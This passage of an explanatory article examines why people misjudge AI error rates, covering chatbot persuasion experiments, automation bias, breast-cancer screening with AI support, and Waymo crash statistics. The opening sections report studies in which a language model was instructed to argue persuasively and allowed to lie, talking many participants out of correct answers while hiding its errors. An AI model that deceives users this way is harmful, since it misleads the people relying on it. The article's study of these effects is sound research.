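Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied less on an adviser with a bad record, while those who didn't learn it made no significant adjustment. Among participants who got no feedback, the model flipped 89% of the answers they were unsure about and 44% of those they were sure about. The third experiment is stronger evidence than the first two because the researchers decided at random who would get feedback, while the first two took place at different times.

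Even feedback had a limited effect. In the first experiment, 61% of people followed the adviser on the fifth question after learning four times in a row that it was wrong. The figure fell to 21% only among people who were initially very confident of a correct answer. That is well above the roughly 3% who would have switched by chance, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

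### How many errors people noticed

At the end, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often). In the first experiment, where they had feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the adviser that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half the time and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. In the second experiment, where they had no feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so people had some sense that a bad adviser was making mistakes but couldn't tell one that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong.

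By a rough calculation, the people without feedback could have caught few of the adviser's errors. Half of the wrong answers in the first four conversations matched a mistake the participant had already made, so there was little reason to question them. On the other half, the participant had started with the right answer, and the adviser talked them out of it 53% of the time. If people accepted every error that matched their own, they resisted only 47% of the other half, or about 24% of all errors. An adviser that was always wrong would then have had an observed error rate of 24% at most.

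Resisting an error didn't make people warier of the adviser later, either. The researchers suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than those who hadn't.

The adviser's arguments helped to hide its errors. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the adviser changed their answer to the fifth question, compared with 17% of those who saw only a line stating which answer was supposedly correct.

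These experiments exaggerate the danger in some ways. They used a model that was instructed to persuade people and allowed to lie, whereas an ordinary chatbot is wrong by accident and less often. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations. The experiments also withheld feedback rather than delaying it.

Telling people in advance how accurate a system is may not make up for a lack of feedback. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 people to forecast share prices with an algorithm's help. They told some participants that the algorithm's forecasts were off by about 5% on average, and others about 18%. Participants who had no practice rounds relied on the good and bad algorithms to a similar degree. Practice made people rely less on both, but they still gave the bad algorithm some weight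 when they could work out that they did better on their own, and this made their forecasts worse.

Seeing results doesn't always expose an AI's errors either, because the results can be hard to interpret. DHInsights describes experiments in which an AI misclassified patients' sensitivity to a treatment. In one, patients healed just as often without the treatment, but the doctors taking part did not notice. A patient who gets better after a useless treatment looks like a success unless somebody compares them with untreated patients.

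### The comparison with human advisers

In the fourth chatbot experiment, some participants took advice from another participant and others from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. The advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone learned the correct answer after each one. Across all five conversations, people advised by the AI ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for those advised by a human. The AI had an advantage from the first conversation, when 83% of people who disagreed with it switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser.

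| | Human, right half the time | Human, always right | AI, right half the time | AI, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | 45% | 51% | 55% | 90% |
| How often the adviser was wrong (1–7) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Likelihood of following its advice in real life (1–7) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

A perfect record made people much more willing to follow the AI, but had no significant effect on their willingness to follow a human. When people learned about both advisers' errors equally quickly, their impressions of how often the human and the AI erred did not differ significantly.

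That result counts against the idea that people exaggerate AI's errors simply because a machine made them, but the comparison has a weakness. The researchers called every adviser "an advisor" and didn't say whether it was a person, and 53% of the participants who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. Among those who did talk to the AI, 94% thought so.

The human advisers were also amateurs at a hard task. About half the time, they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were typically a quarter as long as the AI's. When defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A colleague who knows the subject would probably be more persuasive.

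Human advisers were also less successful than the AI at defending wrong answers. In the fifth conversation, they won people over 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The AI's smaller gap might mean that its errors are harder to spot, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Every group in this experiment received feedback, so it can't show whether people without feedback would overlook a human adviser's errors as easily as an AI's.

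### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers studied this kind of over-reliance, called automation bias, long before chatbots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka divided the errors it causes into two types. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. They make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.

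Skitka's *Automation* describes an early experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to respond when a gauge entered its danger zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that signaled when to act. The experimenters warned them that the aid was imperfect but said the instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to signal six times and gave the wrong instruction six times.

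Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to mention, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although they could have seen at a glance from the instruments that these were wrong. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

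One explanation is that people treat the computer as a member of the team. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) compares the students' behaviour to people making less effort when others share the work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that experts as well as beginners become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

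A chatbot user who follows bad advice makes an error of commission. If the user asks for a list of the risks in a contract and doesn't notice that the chatbot left out the most important one, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are probably harder to discover afterwards, because the chatbot's answer contains no false sentence.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

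Members of the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted their first answer, and accepted wrong advice in 9.0%. The figures for the cadets were 44.4% and 3.9%. Rejecting correct advice was therefore five times as common as accepting wrong advice among the public, and 11 times as common among the cadets.

These percentages include cases where the AI was right, so they don't show how likely people were to follow a wrong recommendation. The public followed an estimated 18.2% of wrong recommendations and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

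The study counts every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, a broader meaning than in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments. Neither group's switching rate differed significantly between the AI and the human, so the high rejection rates seem to reflect participants' confidence in their own judgment more than distrust of machines.

The aircraft adviser gave only a verdict, with no argument to support it, and participants had a guide to the shapes that they could check for themselves. This may explain why they rejected so much correct advice, while other people let a chatbot talk them out of answers they were sure of. Reluctance to take an AI's advice isn't limited to students. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

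### Correcting a score that is plainly wrong

The aircraft and chatbot experiments measured whether people took advice, while the labelling experiment mentioned earlier measured whether experts would correct an error they could easily detect. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise scored 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

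The score of 5 was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the right score. Some teachers saw a checklist with four correct answers, so the right score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one correct answer, so the right score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

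When the score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and by 1.59 if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. The unadjusted difference of 0.20 points is about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the teachers' scores were off by about 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, which was not a significant difference.

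The researchers attribute the effect largely to a belief that the algorithm was competent. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers, on average, rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague. Whatever the reason, the AI label made teachers more tolerant of one kind of mistake. If a school measured error by how far teachers moved each score, harsh AI marking would look more accurate than equally harsh human marking.

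### How aversion and automation bias fit together

Algorithm aversion and automation bias can affect the same person on the same day, though they seem like opposites. Aversion, as Dietvorst and colleagues described it, is a reaction to errors that people see, while automation bias causes people to miss errors or let them stand. An employee who catches an absurd mistake in an AI system's report may complain about it for weeks and still overlook plausible mistakes in the next report.

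People can overestimate how often a machine errs while missing many of its errors. Skitka's students thought the aid failed to alert them to about 19% of events, when the true figure was 6%. The warning that the aid was imperfect may have raised their estimates. Yet they missed two in five of the events it didn't mention, which shows that people who think a machine often errs won't necessarily check its work.

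The formula for the observed error rate (the true rate multiplied by the share of errors discovered) can show when the net effect favours AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system and a worker both make errors in 5% of their outputs, and that colleagues eventually discover half of the worker's errors, for an observed rate of 2.5%. Suppose people also react so strongly to AI's errors that they give each one they notice twice the weight they give a worker's error.

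| Share of the AI's errors discovered | Observed error rate of the AI | Rate as it seems to people | Observed error rate of the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The AI seems worse than the worker if people discover more than a quarter of its errors, and better if they discover less. If they discovered only 10%, the AI would still seem slightly better even if it made twice as many errors as the worker, because its observed error rate of 1% would count as 2%. The more strongly people react to the AI's errors, the fewer they have to discover before it seems worse. If each error counted triple instead of double, the dividing line would fall from 25% to about 17%.

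An AI system sits nearer the top of this table when its mistakes are obvious and feedback is prompt, and nearer the bottom when users can't answer the questions themselves, its explanations are persuasive and feedback is lacking. The same chatbot can therefore seem unreliable to an accountant who asks it about tax and reliable to one who asks it about medicine, even if it is wrong equally often on both subjects.

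An employer can estimate the share of errors that staff catch by planting some in the AI's output. Staff might catch 35% of the planted errors, about the share of wrong instructions that Skitka's students resisted. If they also reported errors in 2% of the AI's real outputs, its true error rate would be about 5.7% (2 ÷ 0.35). If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the true rate is higher than this estimate.

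## Breast cancer screening: false alarms now, missed cancers later

Radiologists who check mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, can make two kinds of error. They can raise a false alarm by calling a woman back for more tests when she doesn't have cancer, or miss a cancer by telling a woman who has one that her images look normal. Further scans or a biopsy reveal a false alarm, usually within weeks, but a missed cancer may take years to come to light, and some never do.

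An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, these cancers are typically more aggressive than others, and their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of mistakes, though. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms from 119 Swiss cases. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82, so most of these cancers were not reading errors. The count also leaves out missed cancers that the next round of screening finds, or that grow too slowly ever to cause symptoms.

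Human readers miss many cancers even when they work in pairs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram but screening detected only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

### Stopping the count early

In an example with invented numbers, two clinics each screen 10,000 women, and one calls back far more women than the other. All the false alarms become known within three months, but only a tenth of the missed cancers do. The rest take up to two years.

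| | Clinic that calls back few women | Clinic that calls back many women |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 120 | 150 |
| Missed cancers | 30 | 10 |
| Errors known after three months | 123 | 151 |
| Errors known after two years | 150 | 160 |

After three months, almost all the known errors are false alarms, and the clinic that calls back many women looks 23% more error-prone than the other clinic. After two years the difference is only 7%, and the clinic that calls back many women has missed a third as many cancers as the other. Most patients would consider missed cancers far more important than false alarms.

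An early count therefore favours whoever calls back fewer women. It would make an AI system that found extra cancers but raised more false alarms look worse than one that raised few alarms and missed many cancers.

### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured both false alarms and missed cancers. It enrolled almost 106,000 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that a computer randomly assigned the women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, radiologists used an AI system called Transpara.

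Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to read the images without the marks first. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

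The researchers published their results in three stages. In this table, the AI-supported group comes first in each pair of figures.

| Published | Women analysed | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | False alarms | Interval cancers, per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80,033 | 6.1 and 5.1 | 1.5% and 1.5% | Not yet known |
| February 2025 | 105,915 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 1.5% and 1.4% | Not yet known |
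| January 2026 | 105,915 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | 1.55 and 1.76 |

The 2023 analysis was a safety check. As Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI-supported group's lead in detection fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The results then showed that detection had not dropped, even though the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but did not yet show that AI support helped find more cancers.

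By February 2025, results showed that radiologists with AI support had found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, an increase of 29%. They had raised 772 false alarms, only seven more than the standard group. AI support saved as much work as before, with 61,248 readings instead of 109,692.

Those results also gave an early hint about missed cancers. Because chance decided who went into each group, both should have had about the same number of cancers. Radiologists found 76 more in one group, so they probably missed fewer there. But some of the extra cancers might have been harmless, or the next screening might have caught them in time.

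Hernström and colleagues found the types of cancer somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue and might never do so. Radiologists found only three cases of the slowest-growing kind of ductal in situ cancer in each group. Researchers still had to follow the participants over time to learn how many dangerous cancers each group had missed.

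### Two years later

The last woman joined the trial in December 2022, so her two years of follow-up ended in December 2024. The researchers allowed another six months for diagnoses to reach the cancer registry. They published the interval cancer results in January 2026, almost a year after the detection results.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group. They estimated that the rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial tested whether they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the standard one. They narrowly ruled it out, because the upper end of the interval was 18% higher.

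So by 2026 one could reasonably conclude that AI support had not made interval cancers much more common, but not that it had made them rarer, since a gap of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The university nevertheless headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases".

Clearer evidence of an improvement comes from sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found:

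sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This was 80.5% (338 of 420) with AI support and 73.8% (262 of 355) without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031).

The same figures suggest that even two years was too short to reveal every missed cancer. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, but the standard group later had only 11 more interval cancers. That leaves 65 more known cancers in the AI-supported group, though the two groups were almost the same size. If cancer was equally common in both groups, about 64 cancers in the standard group were still undiscovered, and its radiologists had found about 63% of its cancers at screening instead of 73.8%.

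This is a rough calculation. Chance may account for part of the difference, and the AI-supported group probably had undiscovered cancers too. Some of the hidden tumours may also be harmless, in which case missing them spared women unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of such harmless cancers.

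A single error rate would have hidden most of this. False alarms and interval cancers together come to 854 errors with AI support and 858 without, or 1.6% of women in each group, although AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers. Even after two years, about nine in ten of those errors are false alarms.

### What the trial compared

MASAI compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show whether AI makes fewer errors than people. In the AI-supported group, at least one radiologist read each mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back. The 772 false alarms were joint errors of the radiologists and the software.

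The radiologists often rejected the AI's warnings. Transpara marked 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the alarm was obviously false. They called back only 38.9%, or about 255. If they had called back the other 400, false alarms could have risen from 772 to almost 1,200, though the true figure would probably be lower because some of those women may have had cancer. Software working alone might therefore have made many more of the errors that people discover quickly.

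The trial also avoided the unequal timing that could distort everyday comparisons, because researchers looked for interval cancers over the same period in both groups. False alarms still come to light sooner than missed cancers, but this is true for both the AI and the radiologists. A hospital manager who judged either after three months would know about nearly all the false alarms and hardly any of the missed cancers.

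Radiologists' own impressions may have been less balanced. AI support increased detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI as they found out which of the women they had called back had cancer. This feedback was encouraging, because 30.5% of the women called back in the AI-supported group had cancer, compared with 25.5% in the standard group. But radiologists didn't get this feedback for women they hadn't called back. If the AI gave a mammogram a low score and the radiologist agreed, nobody did further tests that could have found a missed cancer.

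### Learning only from the biopsies

Selective feedback means finding out the correct answer only for some cases, usually those that somebody acted on. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) use a mathematical model to show how it can mislead a supervisor judging a machine. The machine advises whether to take an action, such as a biopsy, and the supervisor makes the decision after also assessing the case. A biopsy shows whether the patient has the disease, and therefore whether the machine was right. Without one, the supervisor doesn't find out and leaves their opinion of the machine unchanged.

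The supervisor knows that the machine is either better or worse than they are, but not which. After each biopsy, they update their belief with Bayes' rule:

new odds that the machine is better = old odds × (chance that a better machine gives this advice ÷ chance that a worse machine gives it)

Both chances are for patients whose true condition matches what the biopsy found. In an invented example, 10% of patients have cancer. A better machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. A worse machine recommends one for 70% of patients with cancer and 30% of those without. The supervisor falls in between, at 80% and 20%, and does a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer seems to be at least 10%.

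With these numbers, when the supervisor and the machine disagree, the supervisor follows the machine if they think it is probably better than they are, and otherwise follows their own judgment. The machine is in fact better, and the supervisor starts out 60% sure of this.

| Patient | Machine's advice | Supervisor's opinion | Result | Belief that the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy finds cancer | 66% |
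| 2 | No biopsy | Biopsy | No biopsy, so the truth stays unknown | 66% |
| 3 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Biopsy finds no cancer | 39% |
| 4 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy finds no cancer | 45% |
| 5 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy finds no cancer | 52% |

A 60% chance that the machine is the better one equals odds of 1.5 to 1. For the first patient, the supervisor multiplies these odds by 90 ÷ 70, because a better machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of patients with cancer and a worse one for 70%. The new odds are 1.93 to 1, or 66%. For the third patient, the machine raises a false alarm. A better machine does this for 10% of healthy patients and a worse one for 30%, so the supervisor divides the odds by three, which gives 0.64 to 1, or 39%.

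The supervisor now trusts their own judgment more. They biopsy the fourth and fifth patients against the machine's advice, and both times the machine proves right. That restores their belief to just above 50%, so they go back to following the machine.

### Doubt that never ends

This back-and-forth can continue forever. Suppose the supervisor always followed the better machine for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. The machine would recommend 90 biopsies that find cancer and 90 that don't. One false alarm lowers the odds by as much as about 4.4 correct alarms raise them, so equal numbers of each lower the supervisor's belief overall. The machine would also correctly advise against a biopsy for 810 patients, but the supervisor would never learn that this advice was right.

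Once the supervisor starts to rely on their own judgment, they do biopsies on some patients whom the machine classifies as healthy. When the results show that the machine was right and they were wrong, their belief in the machine rises again. As a result, the supervisor in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* never fully ignores the machine but regularly overrules it.

The supervisor stops doubting the machine only if the disease is common enough for correct alarms to outweigh false ones. In this example, the supervisor eventually becomes certain that the machine is better if more than about 33% of patients have the disease. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in fewer than 1% of women. At rates that low, a supervisor like this one would doubt a better machine indefinitely.

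### When a worse machine looks better

When a condition is common, selective feedback can also hide a bad machine's errors. Suppose 70% of patients at a specialist clinic need an operation, and only operating reveals whether a patient needed it. The supervisor operates if a patient seems at least 70% likely to need it. This time the machine is worse than the human, but the supervisor believes it is better and follows it.

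Of 1,000 patients, the machine correctly recommends the operation for 490 and wrongly recommends it for 90. That is more than five correct recommendations for every wrong one, enough to strengthen the supervisor's belief. The machine also fails to recommend the operation for 210 patients who need it, but the supervisor doesn't operate on them and so never sees these mistakes.

The supervisor may therefore become certain that the worse machine is better, though this depends on luck. An early run of unnecessary operations could make them return to their own judgment. They would then operate on some of the patients whom the machine turned away, discover its mistakes and perhaps reach the right conclusion. In this example, the supervisor can reach the wrong conclusion only if more than about 65% of patients need the operation.

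Distrust of machines can reduce these problems or make them worse. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a supervisor who gives the machine's mistakes too much weight. In the biopsy example, a supervisor who counted each mistake as slightly more than two would become certain that the better machine was worse. In the operation example, counting each mistake as 1.25 would be enough to stop the supervisor from settling on the worse machine, so the bias would protect patients.

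However, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, an announcement from the two researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, emphasises that people may keep overruling a good machine because they have had too little chance to learn from it, not because they distrust machines.

A more careful supervisor could learn something even from patients who have no biopsy. In the first example, a better machine would recommend biopsies for 180 of the 1,000 patients and a worse one for 340, so the supervisor could tell which machine it is partly from how often it recommends a biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a supervisor who takes the machine's advice into account in these unverified cases always learns the truth eventually. Supervisors could also find out what happened to those patients, as the MASAI researchers did with the cancer registry.

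The model doesn't measure how often real doctors make either mistake, but it shows that a machine can look worse than it is when its false alarms are discovered quickly and its correct reassurances stay unconfirmed.

### What doctors don't hear about their own errors

The supervisor in the model knows their own accuracy and is uncertain only about the machine's, but real doctors often lack the information to judge their own accuracy. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains that a misdiagnosed patient may never receive the right diagnosis, and if they do, the first doctor may not hear about it. Doctors sometimes learn of their mistakes by running into a colleague or receiving a subpoena in a malpractice case. Autopsies, which might reveal other errors, are now rare.

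A survey of 231 emergency doctors working within 100 km of Ottawa in 2006 found that they often did not learn what happened to their patients. They typically heard the outcome without asking in 10% of cases, and looked for it in fewer than 10%. About 77% seldom or never received a summary when a patient they had admitted left hospital, and about 84% seldom or never heard when a patient unexpectedly came back to the emergency department. Yet the doctors estimated that just over half of the most important outcomes occurred after patients left their care.

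These are doctors' own estimates from one region, and electronic records may have made outcomes easier to look up since then. The survey covered outcomes in general, not errors specifically. Even so, the results suggest that an emergency doctor could make the same mistake for years without hearing about most of the consequences.

Sánchez cites an estimate that 5.08% of outpatient diagnoses in the United States are wrong, affecting about 12 million adults a year. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, misdiagnoses 50 of them and learns the outcomes for 100 chosen at random. The doctor would learn of five errors on average, which is 5% of the known outcomes but 0.5% of all patients.

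Doctors don't learn the outcomes of a random sample of patients, though. Patients who were harmed may avoid the doctor responsible, which would make the error rate the doctor sees too low. If colleagues mostly passed on news of surprising cases, that rate would be too high. Doctors without outside feedback have to judge their own performance, and the weakest performers tend to do this least accurately.

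*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* warns that overconfident doctors may stop considering other diagnoses too early, while underconfident ones may order unnecessary tests. Because doctors' confidence can be too high or too low, it is hard to say how far missing feedback lowers their estimates of their error rate overall, and the Ottawa survey didn't ask them for one.

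The distortion could be large. If a hospital checked every diagnosis from an equally accurate AI tool, it would find 50 errors in 1,000 cases, ten times as many as the doctor in the example had heard about.

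## Driverless cars: unequal reporting of crashes

American crash records cover driverless cars more fully than human drivers, much as the AI tool is fully checked while the doctor rarely hears about misdiagnoses. A company that runs driverless cars must report most crashes to the federal government within days or weeks. A human driver who dents someone's bumper may settle with the owner and tell nobody else.

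That driver knows about the crash immediately, but it never enters the statistics. It therefore affects the observed error rate as an undiscovered error would, and the problem is more missing records than late ones. Data on human drivers' crashes also arrives later, however. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared automated vehicles with human drivers, using a federal file on automated vehicles that ran to August 2026 and a national sample of police-reported crashes that stopped at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of the 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes were too recent to compare with human ones.

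### What companies and drivers report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required these reports since 2021. The current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

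| Deadline | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Any other crash likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and cheaper ones if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

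A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit is enough to trigger the reporting deadline, even if the company hasn't verified it. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Earlier, stricter versions of the order covered any physical contact and gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency saw little benefit in the one-day deadline because it often didn't follow up for several days.

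Comparing crash counts from before and after June 2025 is risky because the reporting rules changed. If another car gently bumps a stationary driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash. Such crashes used to be common in the reports, so the number of reports could fall even if driving doesn't improve.

Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Many don't report even those crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) mentions fear of higher insurance premiums as one reason.

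Estimates of how many crashes go unreported vary with the method and the severity of the crash. NHTSA's main estimate, from Blincoe, Miller and colleagues' *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (2023), is that the police never heard about more than half of all crashes in 2019, and about a third of those that injured someone. For crashes that damaged only property, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cites an older NHTSA estimate of 60%. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) found that about 30% of all crashes went unreported, compared with 47% in a similar 1981 survey. NHTSA warns that the 2015 data capture only one aspect of the problem.

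### The same cars under three counts

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis and is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. All three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Both totals exclude motorways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use.

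The researchers removed duplicate reports, incidents on private property and events that weren't crashes, such as driving over small debris. That left 736 crashes from all companies, including 372 involving Waymo's driverless cars. They read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

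Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, including 2.35 that injured nobody and 1.49 that caused non-fatal injuries. If police reports cover 40% of the no-injury crashes and two-thirds of the non-fatal injury crashes, the true rates are about 5.9 and 2.2. Adding the few fatal crashes and those of unknown severity, uncorrected, brings the total to 8.3.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate |
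|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | Police-reported | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.83 |
| All 372 | Police-reported plus estimated unreported | 7.4 | 8.3 | 0.89 |
| The 64 worth reporting to police | Police-reported | 1.3 | 4.1 | 0.32 |

Dividing reported crashes by miles driven suggests that Waymo crashed 83% more often than people. After the human figure is corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's crash rate is 11% lower than the human rate, and when crashes of similar severity are compared, it is 68% lower. The 11% figure is still unfair to Waymo, because its reports included contact so slight that many drivers wouldn't call it a crash. The correction is also rough, since it applies national estimates to four cities.

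The estimate that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues believe they were cautious, partly because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they marked "yes" and 42% of those they marked "maybe". But police were also involved in 16% of the crashes they rejected. These percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Police may be more likely to attend when a robotaxi is blocking the road, so the extra cases don't prove that the count was too low. Even if Waymo had 50% more reportable crashes than the researchers counted, its rate would still have been less than half the human one.

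Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure was based on two crashes.

### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's staff have published similar comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. They count crashes per driverless mile, regardless of fault, and compare that rate with the human rate on surface streets in the same areas. Their first large study, by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study corrected for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting, and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. A follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

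Waymo's latest update covers more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841. That works out to about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or roughly 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

Both rates are about two and a half times those in the IIHS study, which found 1.49 for people and 0.28 for Waymo. This is probably because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported human crashes and counts any reported injury, whereas IIHS left out some minor ones, such as when a person complained of pain but left the scene. But the reduction in injury crashes is almost the same, at 82% in Waymo's analysis and 81% in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes is therefore unlikely to have created Waymo's advantage, although both analyses rely on the company's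 mileage and crash reports.

Another way to get around under-reporting is to count only events that are hard to leave out of the records, such as airbag deployments or serious injuries. In its update to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer airbag crashes and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. However, severe crashes are rare. According to Waymo, the 94% represents 47 fewer crashes than expected, or about three instead of 50. One more crash would have reduced the figure to about 92%.

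Comparing insurance claims does not require police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This was also company research, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

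### Fewer injuries and better driving

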